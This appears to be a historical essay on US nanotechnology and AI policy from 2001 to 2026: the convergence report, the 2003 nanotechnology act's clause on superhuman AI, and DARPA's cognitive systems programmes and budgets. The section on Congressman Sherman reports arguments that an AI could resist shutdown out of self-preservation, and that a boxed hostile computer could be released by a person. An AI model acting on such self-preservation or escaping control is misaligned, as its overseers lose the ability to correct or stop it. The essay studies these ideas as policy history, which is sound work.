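The timing rules out most of that credit. Fiscal 2002 had begun two months before the workshop, and the President sent Congress his request for fiscal 2003 four months before the report came out. Officials could not have used the published report until they drafted the 2004 request, and by then growth had slowed. Spending kept rising to about $1.9 billion in 2010 and then fell. The report may have helped sustain enthusiasm, but the big increases came before it, so the convergence initiative seems more like a result of the nanotechnology boom than a cause.

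Even these totals overstate the new money. The initiative has no central fund, so each year officials add up what NSF, the Department of Energy, the Pentagon, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies spend on nanoscale research. The $270 million for 2000 went to work that those agencies were already funding before the initiative began, and a laboratory could have its materials research counted by describing it as nanoscale research. None of the initiative's main budget categories was for AI or robotics.

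The nanotechnology initiative did acquire a safety budget, which paid for studies of whether tiny particles harm workers, consumers or wildlife. From the middle of the decade, officials reported this environment, health and safety spending separately. It was roughly $35 million in fiscal 2005, or 3 percent of the total. Congress had written the initiative into law in December 2003 and set aside money for social research.

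The convergence initiative itself had much less recorded funding. NSF people organised annual conferences in Los Angeles, New York and Hawaii between 2003 and 2005. NSF's engineering directorate also supported publication of the third volume through a grant that bought copies to distribute among scientists. Bainbridge and Roco wrote in that volume that the first conference had asked whether visionary activities would have any impact. They said later meetings had replaced this question with "how and when?", though the budget record did not justify dropping the first question.

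### Did the sciences converge?

A roadmap can influence research without dedicated funding if researchers take up its ideas. Bainbridge and Roco included a chapter by Evan Michelson on measuring this uptake through government spending, university programmes, corporate alliances, companies' moves into new technologies and patent citations. Most later tests have relied on publications.

Coenen reviewed the early evidence and found that papers in the areas where the four fields overlap had increased markedly over the previous ten years. This growth had begun before the 2001 workshop. But the vocabulary of convergence had hardly spread among scientists. Terms such as NBIC appeared occasionally at scientific conferences and in grant proposals, and far more often in ethics, policy advice and social science.

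This counts against both usual explanations. The trend is too old for the report to have steered it, and few scientists relabelled their work except when asking for money. Coenen suggests that the concept was too general to help anyone think of a specific project. Van Lente's theory of promises and requirements would predict the same result, since engineers could not tell from "convergence" what to build.

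Coenen listed brain–machine interfaces, speech recognition, language processing, artificial neural networks and computer vision among the fields where convergence was really occurring. He noted that the same fields kept appearing under successive labels. For AI researchers, then, "converging technologies" was another label that could be applied to their work.

The philosopher Joachim Schummer tested the claim of unity within nanotechnology, where it should have been strongest. In a 2004 paper in *Scientometrics*, he analysed co-authorship across disciplines in more than 600 articles from "nano" journals of 2002 and 2003. He found no unusual degree of collaboration. The field looked to him like a set of separate disciplines that shared little beyond the prefix "nano", with physicists working with physicists and chemists with chemists.

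Alan Porter and Jan Youtie reached a more favourable result in *How interdisciplinary is nanotechnology?* (2009). They looked at references instead of authors and found that nanotechnology papers cited research from many disciplines. The two findings are compatible, because reading another field's papers is much easier than running a project with its members. But citing many disciplines is weak evidence of the unification of the sciences promised in the report.

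Schummer's later history of the idea, *From Nano-Convergence to NBIC-Convergence* (2009), argues that the word "convergence" has a goal built into it. Saying that fields are converging implies a point at which they will meet, and whoever names that point can present a policy preference as a forecast. The paper's subtitle is a slogan popular with convergence enthusiasts, that the best way to predict the future is to create it. The publication data suggest that the enthusiasts brought about little of the future they predicted.

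### Convergence without enhancement

The term "convergence" caught on more than the report's vision did. Roco, Bainbridge and two colleagues edited another large volume in 2013, *Convergence of Knowledge, Technology and Society*, which extended the idea from four fields to nearly all of science and its uses. In 2016 NSF named "growing convergence research" one of ten big ideas for its future, and in 2019 it launched the Convergence Accelerator, which gives teams from universities, companies and other organisations short-term grants to turn research into something usable.

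These programmes had funding and selection rules. NSF defined convergence research as work on a specific, compelling problem that deeply integrates several disciplines, and applicants had to show that their projects fit this definition. The accelerator's early topics included shared data networks, AI tools for matching workers with jobs, and quantum technology, and improving human performance was no longer the organising purpose.

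It is hard to say how much of NSF's later use of "convergence" descends from the 2002 report. Roco is a plausible link, since he stayed at NSF and kept promoting the idea. But around 2011 biologists and engineers at MIT started a separate campaign for "convergence", aimed at medicine, and a National Research Council report took up that version in 2014. The term therefore had more than one source by the time NSF acted. The safest reading is that the slogan stayed in use but lost its original meaning.

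The Human Cognome Project never received funding under that name. Its nearest successor is the BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama announced in 2013 and which NSF, DARPA and the National Institutes of Health initially funded. The proposal behind it came from a group of neuroscientists and nanotechnologists who wanted tools for recording the activity of every neuron in a circuit. Roco and Bainbridge had called for this kind of partnership, but the similarity alone does not show that the 2002 report influenced the initiative. The initiative's sponsors justified it mainly by the hope of understanding and treating brain disease, and they asked for measurements of circuits, which laboratories can make, rather than a map of the mind.

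### Five visions after twenty years

The twenty visions came due in the middle of 2022. The table compares five of them with the situation then and in late 2026.

| Vision of 2002 | Mid-2022 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast brain–machine links for work, driving, war and sport | A few dozen trial patients, mostly paralysed, control cursors or robotic arms | More patients and much faster decoding of speech; no ordinary use by healthy people |
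| Wearable sensors that track health, pollution and hazards | Watches that check heart rhythm are common; pollution sensors are rare | Similar, with some glucose sensors on sale without a prescription |
| Robots and software agents compatible with human goals and personality | Voice assistants and warehouse robots, useful for narrow tasks | Software agents write programs and carry out long tasks; household robots remain uncommon |
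| Uninhabited combat vehicles and invulnerable data networks | Armed drones are routine, usually with remote pilots; intruders often breach networks | Armies use cheap attack drones in huge numbers; networks are still vulnerable |
| Efficient rockets, robot-built bases and profitable mining in space | Reusable rockets; no bases or mining | No bases or mining |

A generous reader could credit the editors with correctly predicting wearables, drones and half of the space vision by 2022. Part of that success came from describing work already in progress. American forces had fired missiles from a Predator drone in Afghanistan in the autumn of 2001, before the workshop met. The visions were also broad enough to be partly right under many futures, and the editors had made all of them conditional on the correct investments, so a missed date does not strictly refute them.

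Brain–machine links, the first item on the report's list, are its clearest failed prediction. Engineers made good progress on restoring lost abilities, where a patient who cannot speak or move may accept brain surgery for a modest gain. A healthy factory worker who can already use a keyboard has much less reason to accept it. The editors treated the interface mainly as a question of bandwidth and gave too little thought to why anyone would want one.

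Software agents show the opposite pattern, with a poor result on the due date and a very good one four years later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the twenty years were up. The editors were therefore nearly right about the date, but engineers took a different route from the one they expected, training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text without first mapping the human mind. Nanoscale technology did contribute, since the chips that made this training affordable have features only nanometres across, but chip companies had been shrinking transistors for decades and had their own industry roadmap for it.

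The editors expected agents to become useful because they would be compatible with human goals. But companies sold very useful agents while researchers were still working out how to make the agents' goals reliable.

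## Superhuman AI in the US nanotechnology law of 2003

In late 2003 the US Congress passed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which gave the National Nanotechnology Initiative a legal basis and authorised about $3.7 billion for it at five agencies over four years. The Act requires officials to ensure that ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns "are considered" while the technology develops. The concerns it names include the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

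This was an unusually early mention of superhuman AI in a statute. It came from the politics of nanotechnology, and AI researchers played little part. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat on the House Science Committee, was the person most responsible. He thought engineered intelligence could prove as explosive as nuclear weapons.

### The hearing of April 2003

The House Committee on Science held a hearing on 9 April 2003 about the social effects of nanotechnology and the House version of the bill. According to the transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), committee staff used two alarming texts to prepare members. One was a 2000 magazine article by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would make humans an endangered species. The other was Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*,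 about swarms of tiny intelligent robots that reproduce and hunt people.

Four witnesses testified:

- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and software entrepreneur, had written two books predicting very intelligent machines.
- Vicki Colvin, a chemist, ran a centre at Rice University that studied how nanoparticles behave in the body and the environment.
- Langdon Winner was a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute who studied technological change.
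- Christine Peterson was president of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promoted molecular manufacturing, the idea of building large objects atom by atom with tiny machines.

They spent much of the session on toxic particles and on machines that copy themselves. Kurzweil wanted far more money for defensive technologies and pointed to programmers' success in controlling computer viruses. Winner rejected the comparison because computer viruses stay inside computers, whereas nanomaterials would enter bodies and the environment. He preferred small, contained, reversible trials.

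Sherman used most of his five minutes to talk about new orders of intelligence, which he thought could come from genetic engineering, machines or a combination of the two. When his time ran out, he asked each witness how many years it would take any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence beyond any known human's, and told them to "just shout out" a number. He joked that they should choose a number large enough that no one would hold them to it, because the committee would forget it within a decade.

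Kurzweil answered 26 years (2029), Colvin 45 (2048), and Peterson 25 to 30 (2028 to 2033). Winner said "I hope never" and asked why the public should pay to produce "an eventual race of post-humans".

These estimates were guesses made on the spot, and nobody gave reasons for them. Colvin, the only one of the four who ran a nanotechnology laboratory, gave the longest estimate and later told the committee that she had no crystal ball. The exchange is more useful as a record of how the subject reached Congress than as a forecast of when superhuman AI would arrive.

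Kurzweil replied to Winner that people with Parkinson's disease or hearing loss already had computers in their brains, so the technology would lead to "an enhancement of our human species" and not to a successor. An NSF summary of the session, *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), presented this forecast as a goal, reporting that he had said the field aimed to enhance human performance.

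Kurzweil's examples all involved restoration, and he moved from them to enhancement by defining humans as a species that seeks to extend its own horizons. He left Sherman's question largely unanswered. Sherman had cited Kurzweil's own prediction that engineers would build a non-biological intelligence by reverse engineering the brain, and such a machine need not be part of a person. Enhancement was reassuring because it put a person in charge of the new intelligence, but Kurzweil gave no reason why a person would be in charge of every such machine. Colvin nevertheless sided with him when another member asked about it.

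### Five percent for societal research

The witnesses agreed more readily about funding. In 2001 NSF had invited proposals on the societal implications of nanotechnology, but it received few and funded none. A National Academy of Sciences review, which the committee's staff quoted at length, attributed this to the design of the competition. Social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers, societal study was one of six optional elements in an application, and no social scientists sat on the review panels. NSF had since begun to require a societal component in proposals for nanotechnology fabrication centres.

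Colvin proposed reserving 5 percent of the nanotechnology budget for research on its social, ethical and environmental implications, and Kurzweil supported her. Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat whose district included Rice University, took up the idea when the committee met to amend the bill on 1 May. They pointed to the Human Genome Project, which had set aside the same share. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reported that the committee voted the proposal down.

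The House bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so 5 percent would have come to about $118 million. Sheila Jackson Lee, another Texas Democrat, later explained that some members had been reluctant to micromanage the administration by assigning dollar values. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman and the bill's main sponsor, had a better argument. He wanted to build societal research into every nanotechnology centre, and said the genome project, which the other side also cited, had shown that separate ethics research had little influence on the science. A fixed share does protect social scientists from unequal competition, as Sherman and Bell argued, but Boehlert was right to doubt that the protected research would change laboratory work.

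Even with the money, research on superhuman AI might have received very little. Colvin wanted nanotechnologists to decide which future technologies were realistic enough to study. She considered self-replicating machines untenable and fears about machine intelligence too distant to study accurately. She thought health research was the immediate need, so she would probably have advised spending the 5 percent on research on particles.

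### How the wording changed

Sherman had more success changing the bill's wording. The committee accepted his amendment specifying that research on societal concerns included environmental implications and the possible development of non-human intelligence, according to a committee press release carried by SpaceNews. He and Bell also won a requirement that officials report their annual spending on societal concerns, so Congress could see the amount but would not have to set it.

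The table shows the wording in the staff's April description of the bill, then in the House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), and then in the final law.

| Stage | Wording on intelligence | Money for societal research |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, April | General "societal and ethical concerns" | A research programme with no fixed sum |
| House bill after committee, May | "human performance enhancement" and "possible development of nonhuman intelligence" | No fixed sum; yearly report on spending |
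| Law, December | "enhancing human intelligence" and "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" | No fixed sum; yearly report on spending |

The phrase "human performance enhancement" is close to the title of the converging-technologies report that NSF sponsored the year before. The report's editors presented enhancement as a benefit to pursue, whereas in the bill it was a concern to examine.

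The Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) contains the full House's debate on the bill on 7 May, in which Sherman said that new levels of intelligence might become humanity's protector or its competitor, or might regard people as pets. He also said he had just spent two days at a Foresight Institute conference, where he met people from the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with advanced AI. The meeting probably came too late to inspire the clause, because the committee had accepted his amendment six days earlier.

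That day, Bell tried to have the bill name toxicological and environmental impact studies. Boehlert objected that this "overspecifies the issues" and said the administration also opposed it. Yet the same paragraph of his bill already named non-human intelligence, which was much more speculative than lung damage from inhaled particles. One explanation is that mentioning AI committed nobody to anything, whereas toxicology was an established field whose researchers could apply for the money immediately.

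The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19, according to the National Institutes of Health's summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. The Senate's own bill, S. 189, became the final law. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation discussed toxic nanotubes and "gray goo", the popular name for runaway self-copying robots, in its September report on S. 189, *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). The report's summary of the clause on societal concerns referred to legal, ethical, environmental and "other" concerns but did not name AI. The wording on intelligence therefore seems to have come from the House, though it is not clear who replaced "nonhuman intelligence" with the more exact phrase.

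The new phrase is clearer about capability, but it covers only the use of nanotechnology in developing superhuman AI, so a system that owed its abilities to better software would arguably fall outside it. It also does not specify the possible harm. A reader could take the concern to be unemployment, unfair access or loss of control, and an official could satisfy the clause by considering any one of them.

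Congress also ordered a one-time study by the National Research Council on whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines for responsible development. The law lists six subjects for the study, including self-replicating machines, AI and the enhancement of human intelligence. Peterson had instead asked the committee for a review of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The House agreed to that, but the final law specifies "molecular self-assembly", a term chemists already used for molecules arranging themselves into larger structures. The change moved the review away from the factories of tiny robotic arms that Peterson had described.

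### What the clause paid for

Officials could already report substantial spending on societal questions before the law passed. Roco, who led the nanotechnology initiative, attended the April hearing as an observer. Semiconductor Digest reported the figures he gave afterwards, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Societal and educational implications | Nanotechnology and the environment |
|---|---|---|
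| 2002 | 30 | 50 |
| 2003 | 35 | 55 |
| 2004 (planned) | 40 | 60 |

The first column, which combines social research with education, comes to about 4 percent of the initiative's total in each year, close to the disputed 5 percent. The National Academy's reviewers had found that nearly every proposal to NSF in 2001 included an educational component and very few included any social science, so most of the money probably went to training students and informing the public.

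The environmental column has a similar problem. The separate count of risk research for 2005 was about $35 million, well below the $60 million Roco had given for 2004. The most likely reason is that his figure included projects that used nanotechnology to clean up pollution. If so, agencies were counting useful engineering as risk research. Colvin had warned the committee about this, saying that a new way to desalinate water was technology development, not safety research.

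The law helped establish new institutions. Boehlert had opposed Jackson Lee's proposal for a separate centre on societal issues, but the Senate wanted one and the final Act included it. In 2005 NSF awarded $6.2 million to Arizona State University and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara, each over five years, for centres on nanotechnology in society. It made smaller awards to groups at Harvard and the University of South Carolina. The two main centres together received a little over $2 million a year, about 0.2 percent of federal nanotechnology spending at the time.

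The law did steer research, though on a small scale. Social scientists who had won no funding in 2001 now had their own competition and stable funding, so they could hire staff and train students. The law was not the only cause, because the National Academy had recommended more societal research in 2002 and NSF had started to change its rules before Congress acted. Some of the work lasted. NSF's support for the centres ended around 2016, but by then Arizona State had opened a school for the study of innovation and society, led by the director of its nanotechnology centre.

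Some of this money went to work on human enhancement. The Arizona centre made it a research theme and wrote scenarios for public discussion, including one about a brain chip. In 2008 the centre helped run a National Citizens' Technology Forum, in which about 70 people at six sites around the country spent a month discussing nanotechnology and enhancement. Participants tended to put treating disease ahead of improving healthy people.

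The law encouraged events like the forum. Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, had asked the House to require citizens' panels, which Winner had recommended at the hearing. Boehlert replied by citing a study of an earlier American panel, on telecommunications, whose organisers could not identify any effect it had had. The two settled on wording that suggests such panels "as appropriate". Boehlert's doubt was reasonable, since the 2008 forum is not known to have changed federal research spending either.

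No grant or budget line for research on superhuman AI can be linked to the clause. The National Research Council published its review, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006. Its section on responsible development dealt mainly with the effects of nanomaterials on health and the environment, and it led to no standards for AI. The reviewers also concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well manufacturing systems based on molecular assembly would work, and they called for experiments.

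The most likely explanation is that the clause made no one responsible for the work. Congress gave the money to agencies such as NSF and the Department of Energy for nanotechnology, and computer scientists had no particular reason to apply for it. The yearly report had to show only total spending on societal concerns, so an agency could comply without spending anything on AI. Few people in either field were then studying how to control a machine more capable than its makers. The clause was still in force after Congress last amended the Act in 2022.

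### Sherman and machine ambition

In 2003 Sherman told The Hill that engineers might never build a computer that was "self-aware and ambitious". He was more worried about genetic engineers, who start with living material that already has a drive to survive. In *Engineered Intelligence*, a 2007 speech to a healthcare technology conference that he revised in 2013, he expected combinations of drugs, altered genes and implanted chips, which doctors would use first to cure disease and then to enhance healthy people.

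The speech also contains Sherman's clearest account of what makes a machine dangerous, which he called "ambition". He meant an instinct to survive and a desire to affect the world in order to do so. He said that his washing machine did not seem to care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did, and that an extremely intelligent computer might still resemble the washing machine. He said he had urged DARPA to build computers that were as useful as possible "while avoiding self-awareness, or at least ambition". No DARPA programme or budget line is known to have resulted.

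Sherman was right to separate intelligence from motive, a distinction that AI safety researchers also make. But a machine may not need an instinct to resist being turned off. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any system pursuing a goal has a reason to protect itself, because it cannot reach the goal once someone shuts it down. A machine trying to finish an ordinary task might therefore work out the same self-protective behaviour that a mouse shows through inherited fear. If Omohundro was correct, DARPA could not have met Sherman's request simply by leaving ambition out of the design.

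Sherman also anticipated the objection that people could keep a hostile computer in a box. He predicted that somebody would give it the means to act in return for "a good stock tip". He overstated the experts' agreement at the 2003 hearing, claiming that they had reached a consensus of roughly 25 years. Only Kurzweil and Peterson had given figures near that; Colvin had said 45, and Winner had declined to name a date.

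On 18 June 2026 he submitted *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) to the House Rules Committee, which decides what amendments members may offer on the floor. In it he proposed a statement that the government should work with leading AI companies on research to control the ability of AI systems to develop "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication", or to set their own goals in other ways.

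Sherman's amendment addressed loss of control much more directly than the 2003 clause had. He named the behaviour to prevent, called for research on preventing it, and dropped the link to nanotechnology. But he drafted the amendment as a "sense of Congress", a non-binding statement of opinion, and included no funding, deadline or responsible agency. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment or even voted on it.

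## DARPA's cognitive systems programmes, 2002 to 2011

In 2002 DARPA revived the computing office that Licklider had founded and gave it a new goal, to build computers that "know what they're doing". The phrase came from Ronald Brachman, an AI researcher who had just become the office's director. He and his deputy, Zachary Lemnios, presented the plan to academic computer scientists in *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision* (Brachman and Lemnios, 2002). They argued that fast chips and cheap memory had led engineers to build software so large that people could hardly understand, use or maintain it, and that adding parts created more ways for it to crash and more openings for intruders. They proposed building computers that could look after themselves.

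DARPA called a machine of this kind a cognitive system. It would reason, learn from experience, explain what it was doing and cope with surprises. Brachman expected it to run three kinds of process side by side:

- Reactive processes are quick and automatic. A driver brakes without thinking when the car ahead slows down.
- Deliberative processes are what people usually mean by thinking, such as choosing a route.
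- Reflective processes examine the system's own reasoning. A driver who passes the same church twice may stop, decide that the map is out of date and ask for directions.

Brachman was most hopeful about reflection. Ordinary programs tend to fail in situations their programmers did not foresee, but a program that could detect that it was making no progress might try another approach or ask for help.

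Brachman and Lemnios admitted that many of these goals were familiar. They argued for trying again because hardware would soon match the computing power of animal brains and perhaps human ones, neuroscience had produced new models of how the brain works, and AI programs were already doing useful jobs such as recognising speech. They conceded that none of these reasons was decisive alone.

The plan was a form of augmentation, like Licklider's. The first products would be assistants, such as a "commander's associate" that shared its user's experiences, learned from them and took over administrative work. Brachman thought that Licklider's full partnership between people and computers might take another one or two dozen years, which put it between 2014 and 2026. The plan set out a capability, some stages and a loose date, and it came with a call for proposals, but the programmes did not yet exist.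 Brachman and Lemnios used the same article to advertise for managers who would define them and "secure the necessary funding". By February 2003, DARPA listed cognitive computing among its eight strategic thrusts, alongside counter-terrorism and the use of space (DARPA, 2003).

### PAL, the assistant that learns

The largest programme was the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL). In 2003 DARPA gave first-phase awards of $22 million to SRI International and $7 million to Carnegie Mellon University. SRI led a team of more than 20 universities and companies that built CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes). Carnegie Mellon built a smaller system called RADAR.

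CALO ran on an office computer. It followed its user's e-mail, calendar, documents and meetings, and built a model of the people, projects and tasks they involved. If a manager collected the same three spreadsheets before every Monday meeting, for example, the assistant could learn the routine and offer to do it. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2005) states that users would control such a system by giving it "advice", from broad policies to specific orders. The software would translate the advice into executable instructions and ask a question when its confidence in an inference was too low.

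By 2007 the assistants could prepare briefings, sort and rank e-mail and find related documents, according to DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2008). A planning component could recognise the user's task, then suggest the next step, carry it out or delegate it to someone else.

DARPA required formal experiments every year, mainly to measure how much the learning helped. SRI's team let people use CALO for a period, then asked it questions about the users' work that a good human assistant should be able to answer. They compared the full system with a version that had not learned from those users. For RADAR, Carnegie Mellon asked volunteers to take over organising a conference that had just lost some of its rooms. Each had limited time to work through a backlog of e-mail, find new rooms and rearrange the schedule. In both programmes, the versions that had learned did better.

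These tests were unusually careful for the period, because switching off the learning isolates its effect. They are less informative about whether anyone would want the assistant, since a system can perform much better than its untrained version and still be more trouble than doing the work by hand.

The latest figures DARPA published for each year add up to about $257 million for PAL from fiscal 2004 to 2011, with a peak of $49.5 million in 2006. The total includes money for a related command-and-control programme in 2004 but excludes what DARPA later spent on fitting PAL software into military systems.

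From the summer of 2010, the US Army used software from one part of PAL in its Command Post of the Future, a shared planning system. An officer could perform a repetitive task once, and the software would turn it into a procedure that others could run. The software was useful but much narrower in scope than an assistant that understood a commander's work.

The better-known result is Siri. In 2007 SRI set up a company to sell a phone assistant, with Adam Cheyer, a former chief architect of CALO, as one of its founders. The company released an iPhone app in February 2010. Apple bought the company two months later and built Siri into the iPhone in October 2011. Siri took in spoken or typed requests and passed them to online services that could book a table or call a taxi. It learned far less about its user than CALO was supposed to, and its speech recognition came from another company. Siri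 therefore seems to have drawn people, experience and a general design from PAL, more than finished learning software. SRI had also worked on phone assistants for telecommunications companies, so PAL was not Siri's only origin. But without DARPA's money SRI would probably not have had so many people working on assistants in 2007.

### The cancellation of LifeLog

Brachman's office announced another project, LifeLog, in 2003. It would have recorded nearly everything a person did, including e-mails, phone calls, web pages, places visited and the sights and sounds picked up by wearable sensors. Software would have sorted the record into episodes and searched it for routines and relationships. Such a record could have given a software assistant much more information about its user than office files alone.

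Journalists and privacy campaigners attacked LifeLog at once. Congress was already angry at DARPA over Total Information Awareness, a separate project to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism, and cut most of its funding in September 2003. DARPA argued that LifeLog's users would record themselves and control their own data, but this did not address the objection that they would also record everyone they met.

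DARPA cancelled LifeLog in early 2004, citing a change in priorities. The privacy dispute is a more likely cause, though no published document confirms it. David Karger, a computer scientist at MIT, told Wired he was sure such research would continue under another title.

He was largely right. DARPA's 2005 budget documents described a new programme, ASSIST, in which soldiers would wear cameras, microphones and location sensors, and software would pick out the important objects and events of a patrol. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) put the programme's cost at $11.6 million for 2009 and reported an agreement for the Army to take over TIGR, a patrol-reporting system that came out of it. DARPA also planned to add software for matching people's biometric features and analysing interviews with civilians. People living in a war zone had much less chance to refuse to be recorded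 than LifeLog's volunteers would have had, yet DARPA listed no privacy safeguards among the programme's tasks.

### Transfer learning and designs based on the brain

Most learning programs of the time had to start again with each new task. Transfer learning means using what a system has learned in one task to learn or perform another. A program that has played many card games, for example, should need less practice at a new one. DARPA wanted this because soldiers rarely meet the same situation twice. In 2005 it requested proposals for systems that could recognise when old knowledge applied to a new problem.

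By 2009 DARPA's researchers had systems that learned from images and used that knowledge to help a robot grasp objects. They had also improved software for finding names in text by having it apply what it learned from one language or style of writing to another. The budget item that included this work was small, at $17.3 million in 2007 and $10.0 million in 2009.

The call had an effect beyond the teams it funded. Sinno Jialin Pan and Qiang Yang quoted its definition of transfer learning in their 2010 survey, which became a standard reference for the field. Researchers had studied the subject since the 1990s, but DARPA gave them a common statement of the problem and money to work on it, which is fairly good evidence that DARPA steered the field.

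A related programme, Integrated Learning, aimed to build systems that could learn a complicated job from a single demonstration. DARPA reported that the systems could learn to plan medical evacuations this way. Officials also listed contests against human novices and experts as accomplishments, but did not give the scores.

The Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) programme was based on Brachman's second reason for optimism, the progress of neuroscience. DARPA asked teams of psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers to design a complete artificial mind modelled on the human one, with memory, attention and control of its own activity. It planned to compare the designs in a "cognitive decathlon", which would test separate skills such as visual perception and memory.

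BICA's teams produced designs and a battery of tests, but the contest of finished systems never took place. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2007), published in February, described the programme's tasks in the past tense and listed no further plans. That August, Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007) still reported that BICA might lead to a Grand Challenge between rival brain-like systems. Academics kept the name, formed a BICA society and still hold conferences.

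DARPA's next attempt to copy the brain concentrated on hardware. In 2008 another of its offices started SyNAPSE, a programme to build chips whose parts behaved like neurons and synapses, the connections between neurons. Ordinary computers use a lot of energy moving data between processor and memory. The brain stores and processes information in the same connections, and SyNAPSE's engineers hoped to save power by doing something similar.

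IBM, one of the contractors, announced its TrueNorth chip in 2014. It had a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses, and used about 70 milliwatts, less than a small torch. The chip could not learn as it ran, so engineers had to train a network on ordinary computers and then load it onto the chip. TrueNorth succeeded as an experiment in low-power hardware but had little effect on mainstream AI, which researchers were by then developing on graphics processors originally made for video games.

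### Robots that learn to move

DARPA had better results with robots. Most off-road robots in 2004 followed rules that engineers had written and adjusted by hand, and they did badly among bushes, rocks and ditches. In its Learning Applied to Ground Robots programme, DARPA gave several teams identical small wheeled robots. The teams sent in their software, and DARPA ran it on outdoor courses the teams had not seen. Because the robots were identical, differences in speed came from the software.

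Many teams used a method called near-to-far learning. A robot's paired cameras could measure the shape of the ground reliably only for the first several metres. Software used those measurements to label nearby patches as passable or blocked, then learned what each kind looked like. It could then classify more distant ground by its appearance, so the robot could avoid a line of trees long before reaching it. In 2007 DARPA reported that several learned methods had beaten its baseline software.

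A parallel programme, Learning Locomotion, gave six teams a small four-legged robot called LittleDog, made by Boston Dynamics, and asked them to get it across rocky ground. According to DARPA, the laboratory robots could run over such terrain at human speeds, adjusted for size, by 2009. The wheeled and legged programmes together received $12 million to $17 million a year from 2005 to 2010.

The same budget line helped pay for the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars through a mock town with other traffic, which Carnegie Mellon won. Google hired people from several leading teams when it started its driverless-car project in 2009. DARPA's first driverless-car race, held in the desert in March 2004, predated the budget line, so Brachman's vision deserves only a little of the credit.

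### A budget line made from old projects

Most of this work came under program element 0602304E, Cognitive Computing Systems, which first appeared in the budget request DARPA published in February 2005. Its headline figures were zero for fiscal 2004 and $149.8 million for 2005, which made it look as if a large programme had started that year.

In the same document, DARPA explained that it had formed the element from three projects in an older budget line: ST-30, ST-31 and ST-32. Congress had asked for the change in the 2005 appropriations bill. DARPA also listed each continuing programme's 2004 funding in brackets. These sums total $108.2 million, so the real increase was about 38 percent. It may have been smaller, because the list would not include programmes that ended in 2004.

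The old budget line was much larger, at $349.7 million in 2002 and $409.3 million in 2003, according to DARPA's *FY 2004/2005 RDT&E Program* (2003). The new vision can't explain much of that growth, because the President sent Congress the 2003 request months before Brachman and Lemnios published their article.

Some of the work in the budget line had little to do with Brachman's idea. It included research on networks and radios, and $12.8 million in 2005 for a programme, better known as Augmented Cognition, that measured how well soldiers were taking in information. DARPA relabelled this work as "cognitive", which it could justify because either the machine adapted to its surroundings or the user was thinking. PAL, however, was a new programme, which DARPA created after 2002 with new technical targets and a new test.

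### The missing $219 million

In February 2005 DARPA planned to double the line's budget within six years. The table compares that plan with later figures, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Plan of February 2005 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 149.8 | 145.8 |
| 2006 | 200.8 | 159.2 |
| 2007 | 241.0 | 165.4 |
| 2008 | 263.4 | 174.7 (estimate, February 2008) |
| 2009 | 274.2 | 122.8 (actual) |
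| 2010 | 301.2 | 144.2 (estimate, February 2010) |
| 2011 | 309.2 | 90.1 (request, February 2010) |

The 2011 request was $219.1 million below the plan. The documents from the years between 2005 and 2010 give a more complicated explanation than DARPA's loss of interest in thinking machines, which a reader might infer from the 2005 and 2010 documents alone. The explanation is easiest to follow for 2009.

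| Budget document | Figure for 2009 ($ million) | Change | Main reasons DARPA gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | 274.2 | – | – |
| February 2006 | 235.0 | −39.2 | Cut by Congress in 2006; security-aware systems moved to another line |
| February 2007 | 202.4 | −32.6 | More cuts by Congress; self-repairing systems and some mature work moved |
| February 2008 | 145.3 | −57.2 | PAL technology moved to a later-stage line; less for software that coordinates teams |
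| February 2010 | 122.8 | −22.5 | $11.0 million taken for swine-flu vaccine; a $7.0 million cancellation by Congress; a $4.1 million transfer to small-business research |

The decline began when Congress cut $35 million from the budget line's main learning and reasoning project in fiscal 2006, according to DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2006). Smaller general cuts brought that year's loss to $37.4 million, and Congress cut $41.2 million for 2007. Each cut applied to a single year, but DARPA then lowered its planned funding for the following years. Researchers in a programme to design new computer chips for cognitive systems had reported more than a hundredfold improvement in early simulations, but Congress cancelled $10 million of the programme's funding and DARPA planned none for it after 2007.

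Transfers to other budget lines made the fall look larger than it was. DARPA moved its security-aware and self-repairing systems to a project on protecting military information, which received $67.8 million in 2009 and $113.6 million in 2010, according to DARPA's figures. It moved the later stages of PAL to a line for command and communication systems. That line totalled $297.6 million in 2009, according to DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010), so PAL's share is hard to identify.

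The transfers probably account for only a little over a quarter of the $151 million shortfall. DARPA did not publish separate 2009 figures for the security programmes after moving them, but their planned size in 2007 and the reduction in PAL suggest that the transfers removed about $40 million from the 2009 budget.

The reasons DARPA gave in February 2008 were also incomplete. Planned spending for 2009 fell by $13.2 million for PAL and $17.0 million for team software, together just over half of that year's reduction. It also fell by $17.4 million for machine learning and $7.0 million for robots, but DARPA's summary of changes did not explain either of these cuts.

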